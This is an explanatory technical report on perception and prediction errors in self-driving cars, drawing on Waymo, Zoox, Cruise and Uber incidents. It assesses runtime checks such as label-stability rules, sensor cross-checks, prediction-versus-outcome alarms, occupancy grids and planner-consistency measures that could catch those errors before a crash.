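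In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove into freeway construction zones six times after failing to recognize signs closing the ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to a failure to recognize the zone, "and/or" to software that prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. The filing lists no collisions.

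By 29 June, Waymo had updated its driverless cars to recognize construction zones better and give them more priority. The cars also now slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, rather than only a confirmed one. Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis the same summer because their software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

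Slowing down when in doubt is not always enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but continued at reduced speed. The car had perceived the hazard, and the fault was in its response. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Waymo had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

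### Four kinds of error

The table sorts the main cases by what the software had wrong.

| Type of error | Case | The wrong belief | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Waymo, freeway construction, 2026 | A closed ramp or lane was open road (in at least some events) | Recognition, priorities, and speed when in doubt |
| Wrong motion | Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | The rear would keep moving with the hidden front | Software update |
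| Wrong motion | Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Not published, but the predicted path was wrong | Software update |
| Wrong motion | Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | The approaching car would keep going | Software update |
| Wrong motion or intention | Waymo, school buses, 2025 | The car was blocking the bus | Staying still now takes priority |
| Wrong cost of contact | Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Hitting the pole would do little damage | Response to poles, and road edges on the map |
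| Wrong cost of contact, or missed object | Waymo, gates and chains, 2022 to 2024 | Not published case by case | Software updates |
| Wrong reading of a collision | Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | The pedestrian was beside the car | Collision detection |

Few cases in this list involve wrong labels. The companies reported no mislabelled vehicle in the three motion cases, and the software could have labelled the pole correctly and still driven into it. Searching the logs for labels that changed from one line to the next would probably have turned up nothing unusual in most of these cases. The October crash did involve an unstable label, but Exponent traced the dragging to the pedestrian's recorded position. The sample is biased, though, because companies choose what to recall and how to describe it, and a label error that led to a near miss may never appear in a filing.

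The car's own data often already contained evidence against its belief. The rear of the bus was slowing in full view, the pickup was moving straight ahead, and a camera showed the pedestrian's legs while the car dragged her. The software needed a way to revise its conclusions in response to that evidence. The Las Vegas crash is different because the other car had not yet stopped when the software made its prediction, so better use of the data could at most have made the prediction less certain.

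The fixes also differ in how much they depend on the car's belief being correct. Better prediction for articulated buses reduces errors about those buses. The school-bus rule and the mapped road edges limit what the car can do even when its belief is wrong, so they should also protect against mistakes nobody has seen yet, but only near school buses and mapped edges.

Recall filings, like the Tesla crashes, show how these errors happen but not how often. The number of cars in a recall includes every car that had the software, whether or not it made the mistake. Cruise's filing told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but gave no figures. Cruise also described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A single injury in that distance is statistically consistent with a true rate from one in about 900,000 miles to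 one in 200 million.

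## Can such errors be caught before they cause a crash?

By March 2018, Uber's test cars had driven the 11-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles. But the rules that kept the software from predicting that Herzberg would cross were still in place when she died.

Road tests expose an error mainly when it changes what the car does. According to the NTSB, the tablet in Uber's cars showed operators the route and the car's movement, and let them tag an odd manoeuvre or an equipment fault. The NTSB does not mention it showing object labels. If the software had changed its label for someone waiting on the median as it did for Herzberg, and that person had let the car pass, the operator would have seen nothing wrong.

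Uber's record of 37 earlier crashes and incidents gave little warning either. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, a passer-by vandalized a stopped test car. In one of the remaining two, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the other, the test car hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane into the car's lane.

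The bollard crash is the only one of the 37 that looks at all like Tempe, where the software also had to deal with something partly in the lane. The NTSB's summary does not include how the software classified the bollard or what path it planned, so it is unclear whether the software missed the bollard, misplaced it or planned too close to it.

The number of laps also offers limited reassurance. Even 50,000 laps without such a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that it happens less than once in about 17,000 laps. Uber also kept changing the software. The version in the crash was numbered 2018.071, which may mean the 71st day of 2018, six days before the crash. If so, nearly all of the 50,000 laps tested earlier versions.

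### How often labels and tracks change

Developers can check recordings for unstable perception even when the car drove normally. One measure, used in *Beyond Benchmarks*, is the flip rate, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the label of the same object changes. If lidar updated every tenth of a second, it produced about 40 pairs of consecutive readings of Herzberg between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact. The log has four label changes at definite times and "several" more in the middle. If "several" means four, the flip rate was 20%. The flip rate does not detect consistent errors, so software that had labeled her a vehicle throughout would have scored 0%.

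In the Lyft data described earlier, about 2% of objects changed label while they were in view. The rate can be much higher for software that labels every pixel of an image. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that between 16% and 29% of pixels in drone footage changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method. The camera's own movement caused part of this, but correcting for it in one method lowered the average across five scenes only from 30% to 26%. Drone images differ greatly from a car's view, so these figures don't show how often labels change on a road.

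More evidence exists on trackers, which can lose an object's history even when its label is right. An identity switch occurs when a tracker gives a new identity to an object it was already following. A standard test uses nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes. Its validation set has 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) reports about 300 identity switches in those 50 minutes of driving, or six a minute. Systems that use only cameras do worse. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lists 853 to 906 switches for three of them, or about 17 to 18 a minute. These counts may miss switches that reverse within half a second, because nuScenes labels objects only twice a second.

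On Waymo's public dataset, the 2025 tracker switched identities for 0.11% to 0.27% of labelled objects, counted frame by frame at ten frames a second. If the switches were spread evenly, an object in view for five seconds would have a 5% to 13% chance of losing its history. But objects that are distant, partly hidden or oddly shaped probably account for most switches.

*Albireo* (2026) describes how a detector that examines each image separately can drop a visible object for one frame because of blur or a change in the light. The tracker may then delete the object and, when the detector finds it again, wait for several more detections before reporting it. To avoid this, *Albireo* keeps a missing object on its list for up to two processed frames. Extending the limit to five or eight frames made results worse, because boxes stayed on the list after the objects had gone. Cruise's software made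 a similar mistake with the articulated bus.

More accurate detectors are not necessarily steadier. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* compares 11 detectors on Waymo's data using its stability score, where 100 means perfectly steady. The detectors scored between 81 and 85 on vehicles, 66 and 76 on cyclists, and 62 and 75 on pedestrians. The most accurate vehicle detector, which combined lidar and camera, was less steady than lidar-only detectors of similar accuracy. Penalizing a detector during training for making different errors on the same object in frames up to 16 apart raised its vehicle stability score from 80.5 to 86.0 and made it slightly more accurate on vehicles. Training on two altered copies of a single frame produced most of the gain.

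Tests on still images miss many of these errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested three sign-recognition systems on selected night-time images and then on the videos the images came from. The systems' detection scores fell from 90–94 on the images to 61–70 on the videos. The image set excluded frames with severe glare or blur, but a car has to deal with every frame.

### Comparing a label with its own past

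A program can check perception while the car is driving. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes short rules, called model assertions, that flag outputs that are probably wrong. The paper cites the NTSB's Tempe investigation as one reason they are needed. One rule flags an object that appears, disappears and reappears within a set time. Another flags a tracked object whose class changes.

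The rules are simple to write, at no more than 60 lines of code each. To test them, the researchers checked by hand 50 random cases flagged by each rule. The model had made an error in 96% of the cases flagged for flickering and in 88% of those flagged by a related rule about objects that appear only briefly. Both figures come from video of vehicles on a street at night. The alarms were usually right, but the test did not measure how many errors the rules missed.

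Some of the flagged errors had higher confidence scores than about 94% of all the model's detections. High-confidence errors can therefore be caught if something about them changes from frame to frame.

Engineers can also write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives this example:

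∃id@x. (C(id) = car ∧ ◇(τ − x ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(id) > 0.9))

The formula picks out an object, id, at time x. It requires that the object's class, C, is "car" and that its probability, P, is above 0.9 at some later time τ within 1.5 seconds of x (◇ means "eventually"). Formal rules are precise enough for a computer to check automatically, but checking complicated ones can take too much computation. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks rules of this type while a detector and tracker run, and that is connected to CARLA, a driving simulator.

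A rule that allows one label change per second would have flagged an error in the Tempe log 3.8 seconds before impact. The label had changed from "other" to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, and at 3.8 it began to switch back and forth. The car was then about 72 metres from Herzberg and could have stopped in time by braking steadily at 2.8 metres per second squared.

The alarm would have shown that the label was unreliable, but not that anyone was about to step in front of the car. A sensible response would have been to stop relying on the label, estimate the pedestrian's movement from all her recorded positions, and slow gently in the meantime. The car could also have alerted the operator. If the operator had taken two seconds to look up and brake, the car would have been about 32 metres away when braking began, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 29 metres.

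Such an alert would work only if it were rare. Suppose a car passes 1,000 objects an hour on a busy street and 2% of them change label. If every change set off an alert, the operator would hear 20 an hour and would probably soon ignore them. A rule that requires two changes and covers only objects on or near the road ahead would produce far fewer alerts.

Developers often smooth the classifier's output instead of raising an alarm. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a roadworks detector that switches on when its score passes 0.7 and off only when the score falls below 0.45. This cut false detections from 12.3 to 5.1 an hour. But the detector's timing was off by an average of 2.7 seconds, early or late, and a car at 45 mph covers 54 metres in that time.

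Smoothing can also lower accuracy. *Beyond Benchmarks* added its tracking and label-locking rules to the strongest rival system, whose precision rose from 59% to 67%, but the share of signs it labelled correctly fell from 73% to 67%. Part of the loss came from the tracker, which reported signs only after confirming them.

### Comparing one sensor with another

Kang and colleagues also wrote a rule that compares lidar and camera detections. It projects each box the lidar software finds onto the camera image and counts the boxes that overlap no camera detection. If there are any, at least one of the two results must be wrong. The researchers tested the rule on the nuScenes dataset and checked 50 flagged cases. The model had made an error in 49 of them.

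Whether this rule would have fired in Tempe depends on what Uber's cameras detected, which the NTSB did not publish separately. Lidar detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, but she became visible in the video recordings only about two seconds before. If the camera software found nothing until then, the rule would have fired at 5.2 seconds, when the car was about 100 metres from her. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop in time.

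Cameras often miss unlit objects at night, so a car that slowed for every object its camera missed would slow for bushes, bins and parked trailers. Limiting the rule to objects in the roadway would help, and it would still have applied to Herzberg, who was already in the roadway when lidar detected her.

Comparing radar with the rest of the software would probably have achieved less, because radar directly measures only movement towards or away from it. Radar estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software treated her as stationary from 5.2 seconds. But she was about 30 feet to the left of the car's path and 350 feet ahead, so less than a tenth of her walking speed was along the radar's line of sight.

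Two sensors can also make the same mistake. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system and the combined data both missed the stopped Elantra, and their results did not differ until 0.4 seconds before impact.

### Comparing a prediction with what happened

A car's software constantly predicts where objects will be, and a moment later it measures where they are. It can store each prediction and raise an alarm if an object ends up too far from the predicted place, however the software has classified the object.

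In Tempe, the software predicted 5.2 seconds before impact that Herzberg would stay where she was, but she kept walking at about 1.8 metres per second. With the illustrative position errors used earlier, the distance between two readings is typically off by 0.28 metres. A cautious rule might allow three times that, or about 0.85 metres. Herzberg would have walked that far in about half a second.

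Measurement errors alone would exceed that limit about three times in 1,000 comparisons, or roughly once every 40 seconds for each object in view at ten comparisons a second. A designer would therefore wait for perhaps three in a row over the limit. The alarm would then come about 4.4 seconds before impact, while the label was still "other" and before Uber's software had discarded any lidar history.

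| Check | First alarm in Tempe (seconds before impact) | Distance to Herzberg (metres) | Steady braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar against camera | 5.2, if the cameras had not detected her | 100 | 2.0 |
| Prediction against outcome | About 4.4 | 84 | 2.4 |
| Label against its own past | 3.8 | 72 | 2.8 |

These times are calculated from the log and have not been tested. But the check also covers the one-second period when the software steadily predicted that a "bicycle" was travelling up the left lane, an error that a label check would have missed. Her sideways movement alone would have contradicted that prediction about two seconds before impact, when the car was about 36 metres away and could still have stopped, though only by braking hard.

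The check's usefulness depends on how often harmless objects deviate from their predicted paths. In the tests on Tokyo data, a good predictor's three-second forecasts missed by about 0.65 metres on average, so an error of 0.85 metres after only half a second would be unusual. But people do stop and turn without warning. The software could ignore most of these unexpected movements by responding only when an object moves towards the car's lane after being predicted not to.

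The same check would suit Cruise's error about the articulated bus and Waymo's error about the towed pickup, because both vehicles moved differently than predicted while in plain view. It would have been less useful in the Zoox crash in Las Vegas, where the other car behaved as predicted until it stopped.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Software can also avoid an object without deciding what it is. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. When a lidar pulse bounces off something in a cell, the probability rises for that cell and falls for the cells the pulse passed through.

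The usual method stores the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cell is occupied, so each new measurement only requires an addition. Suppose a hit adds 0.85 and a pass subtracts 0.4. A cell that starts at even odds has a probability of 70% after one hit and 93% after three. A few passes cancel a single false echo.

A learned occupancy network does a similar job from camera images, using a neural network trained to estimate which blocks of space around the car are filled. Its output can still be unstable, even without object labels. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* that these networks often flicker between frames and that this harms the car's decisions. They propose an add-on that uses earlier frames to steady the output.

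An occupancy grid would help most with an unfamiliar object standing in the lane. The Elantra in Philadelphia had an unusual outline, and software that only had to detect something solid might have done better, provided the sensors picked it up. But the Ford had no lidar, and a camera network would still have had to work in poor light.

In Tempe the benefit would have been smaller. Uber's software already treated an unknown object as an obstacle once it was directly in the car's way. A grid that records only what is occupied now would have shown Herzberg entering the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared would then have stopped the car just in time, but only if it began without delay. To do better, the grid would also have had to track how the contents of its cells were moving. Cruise's car in San Francisco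 did brake because the space ahead was occupied, but it sent the command only a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian.

An occupancy grid does not correct a wrong prediction. It would have shown correctly where the bus, the towed pickup and the car in Las Vegas were, but the errors were in predicting where they would go next. It would not have shown that the pedestrian in San Francisco was trapped in front of the car rather than beside it, because the bodywork hid most of her from lidar. It also cannot judge the harm a collision would cause, which Waymo's software got wrong for the utility pole.

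### Planners with no labels to watch

Systems trained end to end use a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path, so they may not produce object labels to compare. Some still list objects along the way, including the three camera systems with hundreds of identity switches. For those that don't, researchers can measure whether the planned path jumps from one moment to the next.

Song and colleagues proposed a measure called trajectory prediction consistency, which is the distance in metres between the current plan and the previous one over the period both cover. On nuScenes, four end-to-end planners scored between 0.78 and 0.97 metres with three-second plans. With six-second plans, one of them, SparseDrive, scored 1.99 metres overall and 2.90 on a small set of turns.

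The researchers' own planner, MomAD, generates several candidate paths, picks the one closest to the previous plan and refines it using information from the previous step. On the turns, it reduced the six-second figure to 1.93 metres, and its rate of collisions with recorded traffic over three seconds fell from 0.98% to 0.79%. But on the whole validation set, the three-second collision rate rose slightly, from 0.18% to 0.22%. In a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next, MomAD completed 18.1% of routes successfully, compared with 16.7% for SparseDrive.

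Progress since then has been modest by this measure. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), published in November, reports 1.04 metres for four-second plans, 0.15 metres better than MomAD, and 1.60 metres for six-second plans, 0.01 metres better.

More training data does not necessarily make a planner's successive plans more consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one planner on about 103,000 real scenes and then added about 129,000 simulated ones. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, its overall score rose from 50.8 to 56.1, and its collision score also improved. But in the part of the test that continues each scene with simulated images and reactive traffic, its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3.

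Another planner in the same comparison, DrivoR, dropped from 76.2 to 44.7 when its developers trained it on more data, while a third, DriveZero, improved from 41.3 to 44.0. Rao and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of their own result. They attribute it to training that rewards each plan separately and does not require consecutive plans to agree.

Instability persists in these systems, but engineers can see it only when it changes the car's planned path. In Tempe, the changing label for the pedestrian did not alter that path at first, so Uber's software would have scored almost perfectly on a measure of path consistency until 1.5 seconds before impact.

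*Echo Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a check during training. The network predicts a path from the current scene and then reconstructs the scene from that path, and training penalizes any mismatch. This teaches the network to make plans that fit what it perceives, so the check does not penalize a plan that ignores a pedestrian the network has not perceived.

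Some newer driving models also write out their reasoning before they choose a path, which engineers can inspect. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the written reasoning with the path and can combine its verdicts on five successive plans, covering 0.4 seconds. The researchers tested the combined verdicts on 92 cases, 25 of which people had judged inconsistent. They did not test whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer. The monitor checks only whether the reasoning matches the path, so a model that writes "the lane is clear" and drives on would pass even if the lane were blocked.

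### Errors that pass every check

To pass all these checks, a confident error must stay the same from frame to frame, appear in every sensor's data or in none, and produce no prediction that turns out wrong. The Elantra's absence from the object list met all three conditions for at least a second, because an object that is not on the list has no label to change and no predicted path to compare with its real one. The error in Waymo's damage score for the utility pole would also have passed. The software had the pole in the right place and correctly expected it to stay there, so only hitting the pole could show that the score was wrong.

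Checking repeatedly helps little when a detector keeps missing the same object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which a car approaches a stopped one. The tracker keeps the stopped car through eight consecutive missed detections and drops it after the ninth. Five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten at random, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion. But a dark car that the detector misses in one frame looks nearly the same in the next, so the detector is likely to miss it again.

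Researchers have also tried to detect such failures from a network's internal signals, which could in principle catch an error that looks normal from outside. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses statistics of these signals in a 3D detector over several frames to flag those in which the detector has probably failed. When the monitor caught half the failures, it also flagged 24% of the frames in which the detector had not failed. This false alarm rate rose to 50% when it caught 80% of failures and 76% when it caught 95%. At 99%, every version tested had a false alarm rate above 90%, which is too high for a car to brake at each alarm.
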